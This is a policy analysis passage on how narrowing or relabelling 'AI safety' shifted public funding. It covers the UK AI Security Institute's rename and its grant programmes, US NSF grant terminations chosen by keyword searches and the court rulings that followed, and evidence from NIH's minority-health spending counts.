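A larger budget for CAISI wouldn't guarantee that the public learns more about frontier risk. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. By November the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and still wasn't publishing research, according to ABC News. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

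Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. If both happened, the centre's budget would grow while its independent research shrank.

NIST measures the success of the $16 million increase by the number of evaluation reports that CAISI publishes. If Congress approved the request and CAISI went on publishing nothing, a narrow count would still show a large rise in spending on frontier risk.

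## Who loses when only frontier risk counts as safety?

When a government reserves the word "safety" for frontier risk, present-harm advocates can lose public attention, influence over policy, or money, though not necessarily all three. Experiments have found little evidence that warnings of catastrophe make the public care less about present harms. A loss of policy influence is more plausible, but the case for it rests mostly on argument. The UK's grants for alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) have far exceeded its safety institute's earlier grants for research on AI's effects on society, but nothing on record shows that the alignment money came at the other programme's expense.

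### When a label moves money

Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on AI safety, half of it on frontier risk and half on fairness and privacy, and then decides that only frontier risk counts. If the agency that funds the fairness and privacy research keeps its budget and lists the work as "trustworthy AI" instead, the reported safety total falls to $50 million, but no researcher loses funding.

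Now suppose the legislature had voted the $100 million as a single AI safety fund, with the definition of safety deciding who may apply. Under the new definition, fairness and privacy projects can't apply, so officials spend the whole fund on frontier risk. Fairness and privacy researchers lose $50 million unless someone else funds them.

Fairness researchers can also lose out later, even if all their funding is moved to its own budget line. If a minister alarmed by a cyberattack adds $10 million to "AI safety" a year later and freezes everything else, they get none of the increase. They might have received $5 million of it if fairness had still counted as AI safety. Because nobody cut their budget, no announcement would record the loss.

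### The British institute drops bias

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and also quotes Kyle as saying its work "won't change".

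Both statements can be true only if the institute had done little work on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, implied this when he said its focus had been on security "from the start". If he was right, present-harm advocates lost promised work rather than an existing programme.

The new remit doesn't match a narrow count either. Besides chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, it covers present harms such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and the institute set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. The government dropped bias, which usually involves no criminal. A bank with a biased lending model, for example, isn't attacking anyone. Fraud researchers therefore gained a partner in government, while discrimination researchers lost one. The institute's work also extended beyond crime. In a written statement ten days later, published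 by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said that risks might also come from "the models themselves".

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted two critics of the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, said the government had previously committed to tackling these harms through the agency, and that it was "unclear if there's still a plan" to address them elsewhere. He also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the most powerful internet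 platforms.

The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry's power, had a different complaint. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025), AI Now's chief AI scientist, responded to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She feared that superficial checks would clear advanced models for military use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. She didn't mention bias, and her objection would stand even if the UK institute had kept its whole fairness remit.

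### Where the grants went

The institute's first grant programme was for "systemic AI safety", meaning the safety of the institutions and infrastructure that come to depend on AI. The government promised £8.5 million for it in May 2024. That October, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the institute opened a first phase worth £4 million, with the rest to follow "in due course".

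The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 winners from more than 300 applicants. They include projects on risk training for union workers, on AI that can work out where someone is from a photo, and on disinformation that could cause public disorder after a security incident. The institute announced them under its new name, so the renaming didn't stop research on present harms that it had already invited. None of the 20 titles mentions bias, fairness or discrimination, but the new remit probably isn't the reason. Four months before the renaming, the government had advertised the programme by citing deepfakes, misinformation, cyberattacks and unexpected failures.

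The other £4.5 million is harder to trace. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page says that applications have closed and mentions no second phase, and the government doesn't seem to have announced cancelling one. On 5 March 2025, the institute opened a Challenge Fund, which the UK government described as a £5 million programme reflecting the institute's "renewed security focus". This fund may have replaced the missing phase, but that is a guess based on the similar sums.

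Researchers studying societal effects could also apply to the Challenge Fund. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, an entry in a directory of research funding, lists the fund's priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The societal researchers now had to share a fund with three technical fields, whereas the earlier programme had been theirs.

The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the last and largest programme, a new alignment fund, at over £15 million when it launched on 30 July. By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, and the institute had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

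| Programme | Opened | Total | Size of each grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic AI safety | October 2024 | £4 million of a promised £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million |

The alignment fund is almost seven times the size of the systemic programme's first phase and more than three times what the government originally promised for that programme, but part of the difference is private money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million to OpenAI and also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropies as backers, without giving the amount of each contribution. Canadian and Australian public bodies also contributed. The British public share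 is therefore below £21.4 million, by an unknown amount. Counting OpenAI's contribution as a loss to fairness researchers would be odd, since OpenAI might well not have funded research on biased lending instead.

Grants are also only part of the institute's annual budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, so they don't show how its own staff divide their time.

Alignment researchers haven't received everything they were promised either. In February 2026 the government said a second round of The Alignment Project would open that summer. On the project's page, the AI Security Institute now calls a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", though it expects to offer other academic grants. Both programmes seem to have stopped after one round, so the missing second phase of the systemic grants is weak evidence that ministers had turned against the subject.

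### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Critics of existential risk have often said that it distracts people from the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, used 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, used 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, used 4,800 Americans.

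Depending on their group, participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The headlines were real ones, rewritten with ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone constant. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

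The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, and in February they raised those ratings by 0.18 points. In the June experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result does fit the distraction theory. In May, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment found no such drop. Chance is the most likely explanation. But only the May experiment included British participants, so the June result is weaker evidence against a drop in the UK than in the US.

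These experiments can't tell us much about budgets, because participants could rate every risk ten out of ten without having to divide limited money between programmes, as a minister must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutions' agendas and funding. Five headlines are also limited exposure, and by 2024 many people in the control group had probably already read about AI and extinction, which would make any distraction harder to detect.

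Someone who works in AI governance, and who admits to standing closer to the existential-risk camp than to its critics, looked for distraction outside the laboratory. In the spring of 2023 existential risk had become major news, after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a statement on extinction signed by leading researchers. The analysis compared several measures from before and after:

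- Google searches for prominent present-harm advocates and organisations, and for topics such as algorithmic bias, mostly held steady or rose.
- The advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.
- Two foundations that fund their organisations, Ford and MacArthur, continued to make large grants.

The effects in a statistical model of the search data were mixed but mostly negligible. More interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. The model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of interest, but the author concedes that some probably do. The data also end within a year of the surge in coverage, too early to reflect changes in budgets that governments set a year or more ahead. They include no public research budgets, so this analysis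 can't show whether governments moved money, and neither can Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

### Whose expertise counts

Politicians were able to discuss both kinds of risk in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. But at the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk concerned subjects connected with existential risk. The organisers had said that other international and domestic processes were better suited to present harms. This is reasonable if those processes have comparable influence, but only one of the round tables on risk would have suited a discrimination researcher who wanted to speak to the ministers there.

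The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) gives a fuller account of how people lose this kind of standing. It mainly criticises the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal so abstract and absolute takes priority over everything else. People who object to data centres' effect on the climate, for example, are told that AGI will solve climate change. Engineers then become the default experts on fields they have never worked in, while nurses have to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI. AI Now thinks warnings of existential risk do similar damage by making flawed systems look all-powerful, encouraging a race with China, and reducing policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

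More money for fairness research wouldn't answer this complaint, for much the same reason it wouldn't satisfy Chen, who fears the safety label leaves people with audits instead of power. But AI Now also says that people with practical knowledge have been fighting for a say throughout the past decade of AI development, so a narrow definition of safety can't be the main reason for their exclusion, though it may have made their position worse. AI Now doesn't identify a committee or consultation that dropped someone to make room for frontier risk.

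Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates the social effects of algorithms, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. They object mainly to longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions.

If a trillion people might live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average. A method that ends bias in a country's mortgage lending counts for less in this calculation, however certain its benefits. Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities are experts' personal guesses, since nobody has observed repeated extinctions, and that the calculation leaves out rights that no benefit elsewhere should outweigh. They argue that research on present harms and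 research on future harms could in theory inform each other, but not while one side uses a framework "designed to override the other".

This is a serious objection to allocating money by such a calculation, but governments seldom defend their spending that way. Kyle justified the British institute's work by citing the danger that weapons, cyberattacks and crime pose to people alive today. A ministry could ignore everyone not yet born and still fund tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

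AlgorithmWatch also claims that this style of reasoning "redirects attention and resources" from present harms. Its examples include $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety and the UK's Alignment Project, but these don't show where the money would otherwise have gone. Its evidence on political access is more specific. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. That is a good reason to ask who pays for advice to legislators, although it doesn't show that the adviser kept anyone else out.

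### Funding present-harm research under its own name

One reply to present-harm advocates is that a government can still fund their work as fairness or privacy research. Private funders have supported such work. In August 2023, a few months after the surge in coverage of existential risk, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say over what period. Alarm about extinction may have helped by prompting foundations to support the other side of the argument.

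Public funders have also run fairness programmes, as NSF did with Amazon. Britain's record since it renamed its institute is less encouraging. The government removed bias from the institute's focus without naming another body to take it on. Research councils can still fund fairness projects through their general programmes, but nobody seems to have published a total showing whether they have made up the difference. If they have, the change that worried Birtwistle was mostly in name. Otherwise, British researchers on bias lost the prospect of new money, even though the institute may never have spent much on them.

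A separate name also makes a programme easier to find and cut, which became a practical danger in the US when agencies began terminating grants in 2025.

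## What did the change in US grant vocabulary do to the research it described?

NSF terminated more than a thousand grants, which it chose partly by searching for disfavoured words. They included AI projects on biased medical information, deepfakes and AI literacy. NIST removed "safety" from the names of its testing centre and its research consortium but continued at least some of their work. A narrower definition of AI safety would probably not have stopped NSF from terminating the grants, and NIST might still have changed the names.

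### The warning

In March 2024, an advisory committee attendee warned Albergotti that "AI safety" could become a synonym for "woke AI". The attendee objected to grouping inherently political subjects, such as content moderation, with non-political ones, such as preventing bioweapons. A recent example was Google's Gemini model drawing America's founding fathers as Black. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complained that the confusion of terms "benefits people obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

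In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support while meaning different things by it. AI companies had added guardrails to reduce bias, falsehoods and hate speech in their models' output. When some of these guardrails overcorrected, critics on the right took that as proof that the models were politically biased, and Elon Musk led an effort to make "AI safety" mean removing them. So Musk, at least, had not yet given up the word "safety" to his opponents.

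### A list of words

In October 2024, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then in the minority, published a report claiming that 3,483 NSF grants worth over $2.05 billion promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas. They found the grants by searching project descriptions for 699 keywords and phrases, then narrowing the results in stages.

| Stage | Grants left |
| --- | --- |
| All NSF grants from January 2021 to April 2024 | 32,198 |
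| Contains at least one keyword | 29,099 |
| Contains more than one | 25,981 |
| Keywords appear in phrases that suggest DEI | 12,295 |
| Contains more than one such phrase | 6,580 |
| Words with another scientific meaning removed | 3,514 |
| Staff read 1,461 grants and removed 31 | 3,483 |

Nine in ten NSF grants contained at least one keyword, so the list alone was of little use for distinguishing kinds of research. The later filters did nearly all the selection, and 2,053 of the grants left at the end were not read individually.

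The list includes "biased", "discrimination", "hate speech" and "ethnic bias", but not "AI safety", "trustworthy", "fairness", "robustness" or "misinformation". Suppose two teams apply for money to develop the lending method from the start of this report. One promises to reduce ethnic bias and discrimination in mortgage decisions, while the other promises to equalise error rates across groups of borrowers. They propose the same research, but only the first team's abstract could end up among the 3,483, because it uses two listed terms and the other uses none.

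Some listed words also have technical meanings in machine learning. Researchers call the rarer category in a dataset the "minority" class, and they call a sample "biased" if it doesn't represent the population. A project on detecting rare engine faults could therefore match two keywords without mentioning people. The committee's staff did look for words with several meanings, and they cite research on the diversity of black holes as an example of what they removed.

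ProPublica found that the list still included numerous projects that merely acknowledged social inequality or had nothing to do with the committee's themes. One listed grant had helped middle-school pupils broadcast the 2024 solar eclipse (Michigan Public, 2025).

House Science Committee Democrats (2025) found that the search had flagged most of the grants for their descriptions of "broader impacts". The law requires every NSF applicant to describe how a project will benefit society, and expanding the participation of women is one of the benefits it allows. The Federation of American Scientists had deliberately ignored similar passages when it sorted AI grants, but the Senate staff treated them as evidence of a grant's purpose.

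### New orders and a new agreement

President Trump signed several orders in January 2025. One directed agencies to end what it called "illegal and immoral discrimination programs", and another dealt with free speech. A third revoked the Biden administration's AI policies and called for AI systems free of "ideological bias". In February, NSF began checking its existing grants against the orders. According to Scientific American, it flagged grants containing any of hundreds of words from the Senate report. If a single word was enough to flag a grant, NSF's first pass was much wider than the search that had produced the 3,483 grants.

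The word "safety" came under pressure separately. At a summit in Paris that month, Vice President Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reports that the US AI Safety Institute's staff weren't invited, and that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. The firings affected the whole federal government, and most of the institute's staff were on probation only because the institute was new, so safety wasn't necessarily the reason. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the plan seemed inconsistent with the new commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's praise for NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing.

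In early March, NIST sent a revised agreement to the members of the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advised it on measuring AI safety. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, the new text dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the members' objectives. The old agreement had encouraged members to help find and fix models that discriminate by gender, race, age or economic position.

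The three terms correspond roughly to the three vocabularies people use for this field, and NIST removed them all at once. But the document was a cooperative research agreement, under which a federal laboratory can share staff and facilities with its partners but can't pay them, so nobody lost a grant because of the new wording. Members could continue to study discrimination at their own expense, though they had less reason to do so with NIST. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the directive against ideological bias was raising questions about how NIST scientists would study and evaluate powerful AI systems.

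### Which grants NSF ended

On 18 April 2025, the NSF published a statement of priorities and started terminating grants that didn't fit them (NSF, 2025). It named diversity, environmental justice and misinformation as subjects of the terminated awards. It said it would no longer fund research aimed at combating misinformation in ways that "could be used to infringe" Americans' free speech, and it refused to consider appeals.

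The statement left it unclear whether NSF would keep funding fairness research. NSF said it would not prioritise projects whose benefits were limited to groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex. But it would still fund studies of such groups when the characteristic was intrinsic to the research question, the study filled an important gap in knowledge, and the aim wasn't to broaden participation in science. The lending method arguably meets all three conditions, since nobody can measure ethnic bias without considering ethnicity. An official could have cited the same statement to defend either keeping the grant or ending it.

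Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for research on AI literacy more than a year before it was due to end. She had thought it was her safest grant. NSF gave her no explanation, but she told Miller and Zimmer that the word "misinformation" in the abstract may have been the reason (*National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, 2025). If she is right, the Senate list can't explain her case, because it doesn't contain that word.

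The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* describes a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and others who were helping people detect deepfakes. This research deals with present harms. Most broad counts of AI safety spending would include it, though the deepfake literacy grant is a doubtful case, and no narrow count would.

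The terminations also affected some security work. A spreadsheet that Nextgov/FCW obtained for *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* includes projects on election security and on protecting cyber-physical systems (machinery that computers control), as well as grants from a scholarship programme for future government cybersecurity staff. It is unclear why NSF ended these grants, but one possible explanation is the diversity language in their abstracts.

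Estimates of the number and value of the terminated grants vary:

| Source | Period | Awards | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DOGE, the cost-cutting office led by Elon Musk | April 2025 | 402 | $233 million |
| Nextgov/FCW | April 2025 | About 430 | $328 million |
| Grant Witness | Running count | 1,043 | $616 million |
| Bloomberg Law | By March 2026 | About 1,600 | More than $1 billion |

DOGE called its figure "savings", so the figure may exclude money that researchers had already spent, while the other sources may have counted the awards' full value. The third row adds up the directorate figures in *NSF Summary* by Grant Witness, a project that tracks terminated science grants. This total is lower than the number in Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026), possibly because courts later restored some awards, but neither source explains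 the gap.

Grant Witness attributes 85 of the terminated awards, worth $44.6 million, to the computing directorate. The STEM education directorate lost 417 awards worth $322.7 million, more than half the value of all terminated awards. The computing directorate had made about 1,000 awards a year that mentioned AI terms, so even if all 85 concerned AI, they would equal less than 3% of three years of such awards.

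That low percentage could still include a serious loss for one field. In the Federation's sample, fairness research received only about 2% of the directorate's AI money. If a few dozen of the 85 awards were for fairness, NSF may have ended much of the fairness research it was funding. This is only a possibility, because Grant Witness's summary doesn't sort the awards by topic, but until it is checked, the total for computing isn't a reliable guide to what happened to fairness research.

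The table of terminations also leaves out research that never started, so a proposal on biased hiring software that came back unfunded would not appear in it. NSF returned new proposals that didn't match its priorities, sometimes after reviewers had assessed them. Scientific American reports that new awards had slowed to half their 2024 rate before they stopped completely on 16 April.

### What the courts restored

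Whether researchers got their grants back depended largely on where they worked. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers, who had lost more than $324 million (*Thakur v. Trump*). NSF reinstated the awards the order covered.

Other plaintiffs did less well. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *New York v. NSF* (2025), concluded that it probably lacked the power to restore grants to universities in the states that had sued. In September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*, a judge in Washington, DC, refused a similar request from scientific associations and other groups, partly because their claims about past terminations seemed to belong in the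 Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The same judge let part of the case continue in March 2026. Under these rulings, a fairness project in Los Angeles could resume while an identical one in New York stayed terminated.

In the California case, agencies acknowledged in signed court statements in the summer of 2026 that they had used keyword searches to select University of California grants. They hadn't accused the researchers of breaking the terms of their grants, and according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, quoted by LAist, they had used "general criteria" instead of assessing each award. NSF had the longest list of the four agencies whose keywords Higher Ed Dive compared. According to the summary of the filings in the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026), NSF told the court it had taken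 its terms directly from the Senate report.

In 2025, when applicants asked which words to avoid, NSF told them, "There is not a list of words." That may have been true of new proposals, since the court statements concern existing grants. But it was poor advice for anyone with an existing grant, because officials could decide whether to look at a grant based on the words in its abstract.

Nine in ten grants contained at least one of the keywords, so NSF would have ended tens of thousands of awards if a match had been enough. Officials must have narrowed the results somehow, and that step probably mattered more than the keyword list. The plaintiffs argue that the terminations violated the Constitution, and the court scheduled a hearing for 20 October 2026.

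DOGE's lead investigators admitted to using ChatGPT for some of the searching at another agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. In May 2026, a judge ruled that the grant terminations there violated free speech and equal protection, and blocked them permanently.

Restored grants could still be suspended. In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging that researchers hadn't properly disclosed foreign funding. Ross (2026) writes in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that NSF had terminated two of these grants in 2025 and the court had restored them. The researchers said they had received no foreign money. Ross, who helps run Grant Witness, suspects that NSF targeted the university for winning in court. The suspensions covered a wide range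 of topics, so vocabulary doesn't seem to have been the reason this time.

### New names for continuing work

The government renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in 2025 and the consortium as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. NIST said the consortium's new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and the adoption of AI (quoted in The National, 2026).

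The consortium's work changed less than its name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups:

- testing and evaluation
- risks and impacts
- the science of evaluation and measurement
- bias and limitations of generative tools
- documentation cards
- chemical and biological security

Chemical and biological security is a frontier-risk subject, and NIST had apparently removed bias from the members' objectives a year earlier. "Bias" may now mean political bias at least as much as discrimination, so the group's existence doesn't prove that the old fairness work survived. The consortium has never published records of its meetings or results, so its work before and after the change is hard to compare.

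In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*. The plan also called for investment in research on interpretability, control and robustness. The White House therefore endorsed much of the technical research that a broad definition of safety counts, and some that a narrow one counts, while opposing the vocabulary of fairness and false information.

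Even "fairness" remained in official speech. The same month, Michigan Public reported that Trump had barred agencies from buying chatbots with "ideological agendas" and promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". He meant political neutrality, whereas NIST's older definition of fairness concerned harmful discrimination, and a keyword search would count both uses as the same term.

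### How NSF describes its AI money

NSF's budget requests changed too. For fiscal 2023, the agency listed "fairness, ethics, accountability" alongside machine learning and robotics when describing its AI research. For fiscal 2024, NSF (2023) asked for $11.314 billion and promised to promote "equitable access" to scientific learning. The White House summary of that request listed "advancing equity" and fighting the climate crisis alongside American leadership in new technologies. A year later, the White House presented a $30 million pilot programme of shared AI resources as a way to build safe and trustworthy AI.

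The fiscal 2026 request instead tied AI to the January 2025 order and to America's technological leadership. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI as a "Frontier Initiative" under the theme of innovation. None of the headings for agency-wide investments mentions equity, climate or trustworthy AI, though the programme name "Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace" remains. Headings are a weak guide to the research funded under them, so these don't show that NSF has stopped funding work on fairness.

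The terms "frontier" and "trustworthy" could easily mislead anyone who counts words. "Frontier" here means the leading edge of science, not frontier risk, so a search for it would match NSF's whole AI initiative. A search for "trustworthy" would match a cybersecurity programme.

Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reports that the administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, $4.9 billion less than the year before, but wanted to keep AI funding at its current level. The NSF request put AI at $655 million, up from $636 million, which would have raised AI's share of the agency's budget from about 7% to about 17%. The request doesn't show how much of the AI money would go to safety, however safety is defined.

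### Was breadth to blame?

NIST's revised agreement is the best evidence that a broad definition of AI safety exposed all safety work to attack. Officials removed "AI safety" in the same edit as "AI fairness", as if both belonged to one political programme, roughly as the attendee had predicted. A researcher studying loss of control could reasonably conclude that the field lost its name because it shared a label with bias research.

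Vance's speech suggests a different cause. He contrasted safety with winning, an objection that applies to research on catastrophic risk at least as much as to research on bias. The UK's experience suggests the same. Its institute had focused on severe risks from advanced models, yet the government removed "safety" from the institute's name within days of the Paris summit. A narrow remit evidently didn't protect the word there, although the government also ruled out work on bias at the same time.

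The American institute's case can't settle the question because critics could have disliked any part of its broad original mandate. The critics also did the institute limited financial damage, since Congress didn't cut its appropriation.

Neither explanation is needed to account for the grant terminations, because a campaign against DEI and misinformation research is enough to explain them. More than nine in ten of the awards in Grant Witness's count came from outside the computing directorate, in fields such as education, geoscience and biology, where the definition of AI safety was irrelevant. The lending method's abstract would have contained the same listed words even if everyone had always called it fairness research instead of AI safety.

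A broad definition of AI safety could still have hurt individual researchers through the wording of their abstracts. A robustness researcher who added a paragraph on discrimination to suit a call for trustworthy AI would have added words from the Senate list. Removing that paragraph would have made the grant safer without changing the experiments.

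## How can spending be compared before and after the words changed?

The safest way to compare spending is to classify each grant by its pre-2025 abstract and then track its funding. Most published counts can't do this because they rely on current titles and abstracts, so they change if applicants replace "fairness" with "reliability" when describing the same research. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, sorted NSF grants by their current titles and abstracts, and warned that it might have missed aims that appear only in the full applications.

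Nobody appears to have measured this effect in AI grants. The best evidence comes from health research, where an official US count changed abruptly in 2025.

### How the minority health count broke

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, uses software to sort its awards into more than 300 spending categories based on each award's title, abstract, statement of public health relevance and specific aims. NIH reports the totals to Congress every year. In March 2025, NIH told its staff to review awards before releasing money. If an award didn't support DEI activities but contained "DEI language", staff had to request a version without that language. A federal court struck down the directives in June.

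*Still funded, no longer counted*, an October 2026 preprint by Xie, Zhang and Wang, compared the fiscal 2024 and 2025 summaries of 37,790 awards that NIH continued to fund. It focused on the category for racial and ethnic minority health, which kept 99.4% of the 778 projects whose summaries stayed the same but only 15.7% of the 281 whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. Some of the projects that dropped out kept a related label, such as health disparities, but 110, with $59.5 million in 2025 funding, had no related label.

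The software might have corrected earlier mistakes, so the researchers checked whether the projects had belonged in the category. They first took 20 projects that no longer named the population but had strong independent evidence of studying it, such as clinical trial records from before 2025. Two reviewers, who didn't know which projects had kept the category, agreed that all 20 had met its definition in 2024. NIH's software had removed 17 of them from the category. In a random sample of 50 from the other 220 projects that had lost both the name and the category, reviewers judged that 42 had met the definition. Two of the three reviewers had co-written the preprint, and all three knew what it was testing, so the blinding was only partial.

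Xie and colleagues call the editing "word targeting", because the text of a summary predicted which names disappeared. Reviewers of awards usually kept harmless phrases such as "a minority of cells", but a population's name was more likely to be removed if it appeared in the same sentence as a term from the Senate list. Knowing whether a project had studied the population barely improved the prediction. They call the result "uncounted science", research that a funder still pays for but no longer counts.

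NIH's published figure for minority health research fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion in a year, about 26%, and rewording explains only part of the fall. In the slightly narrower set of awards that Xie and colleagues analysed, continuing projects that lost the name and were then no longer counted in the category accounted for about a fifth of the net fall. Awards with no entry for 2025 reduced the total by far more, and new awards offset only part of that reduction.

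### Did the research change as well?

The reviewers also compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had lost the name. In 49, the edit had recast an aim or another part of the study that concerned the population, and in 20 it had changed only the wording. On their own, 63 of the 70 new summaries no longer met the category's definition, so the software had classified most of the new text correctly.

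The preprint's main stated limitation is that the edited record can't show whether the research itself changed. A team might rewrite its aims to get its money released and then carry on as before, or it might do different work. There is little outside evidence. For seven of the 17 projects that NIH's software dropped, both reviewers found current research that met the definition, and for five of those seven the evidence was a trial still listed as active. Other evidence suggests that some research may have changed. Where a summary had dropped a population's name, 15.6% of the linked trials that had named that population in their entry criteria no longer did so, compared with 4.8% where the summary was unchanged. The numbers are small enough that this difference could be chance.

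An earlier study in *The BMJ* examined 17,701 newly awarded NIH grants and found that words associated with diversity became 25% less frequent between January 2024 and June 2025, according to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher. The steepest drop, of 51%, came between October and November 2024. NIH's guidance came four months later, so it can't have caused that drop. Because the drop was larger than the overall decline, October was probably an unusual month or some of the drop later reversed. A second analysis is more convincing because it compared the abstracts of 1,967 grants with earlier abstracts for the same grants. In 2025, diversity words disappeared from these at ten times the rate of other words.

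Researchers have changed the wording of their grants before without an order from NIH. In 2003, Republican members of Congress questioned NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour, and a list of more than 250 grants reached the agency. NIH defended the research and cancelled none of the grants. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) surveyed 82 of the researchers involved and found that 51% had since removed "red flag" words from titles and abstracts. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Some changed the research itself, with 17% dropping studies and 7% reframing them, in some cases by avoiding stigmatised groups. Only half of the researchers she contacted replied, and they were recalling events from about three years earlier, so these percentages are rough. Kempner pointed out that the missing words made it hard to tell from a keyword search whether funding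 for sexuality research had fallen.

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines economists' papers after the 2025 lists of flagged words became public. At universities that depend heavily on federal money, papers became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use flagged words about gender, race or the environment, relative to papers from other US universities. About half of the decline was in papers mainly about one of those subjects. The rest was in papers that used the words while studying something else.

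It is hard to say which way AI research would differ from health research. Fairness and robustness researchers use many of the same methods, so a machine learning team can probably redescribe a fairness project more easily than a health team can redescribe a study of Black patients. But the shared methods also make it easier for the team to abandon fairness and work on robustness instead.

### Twenty fairness grants

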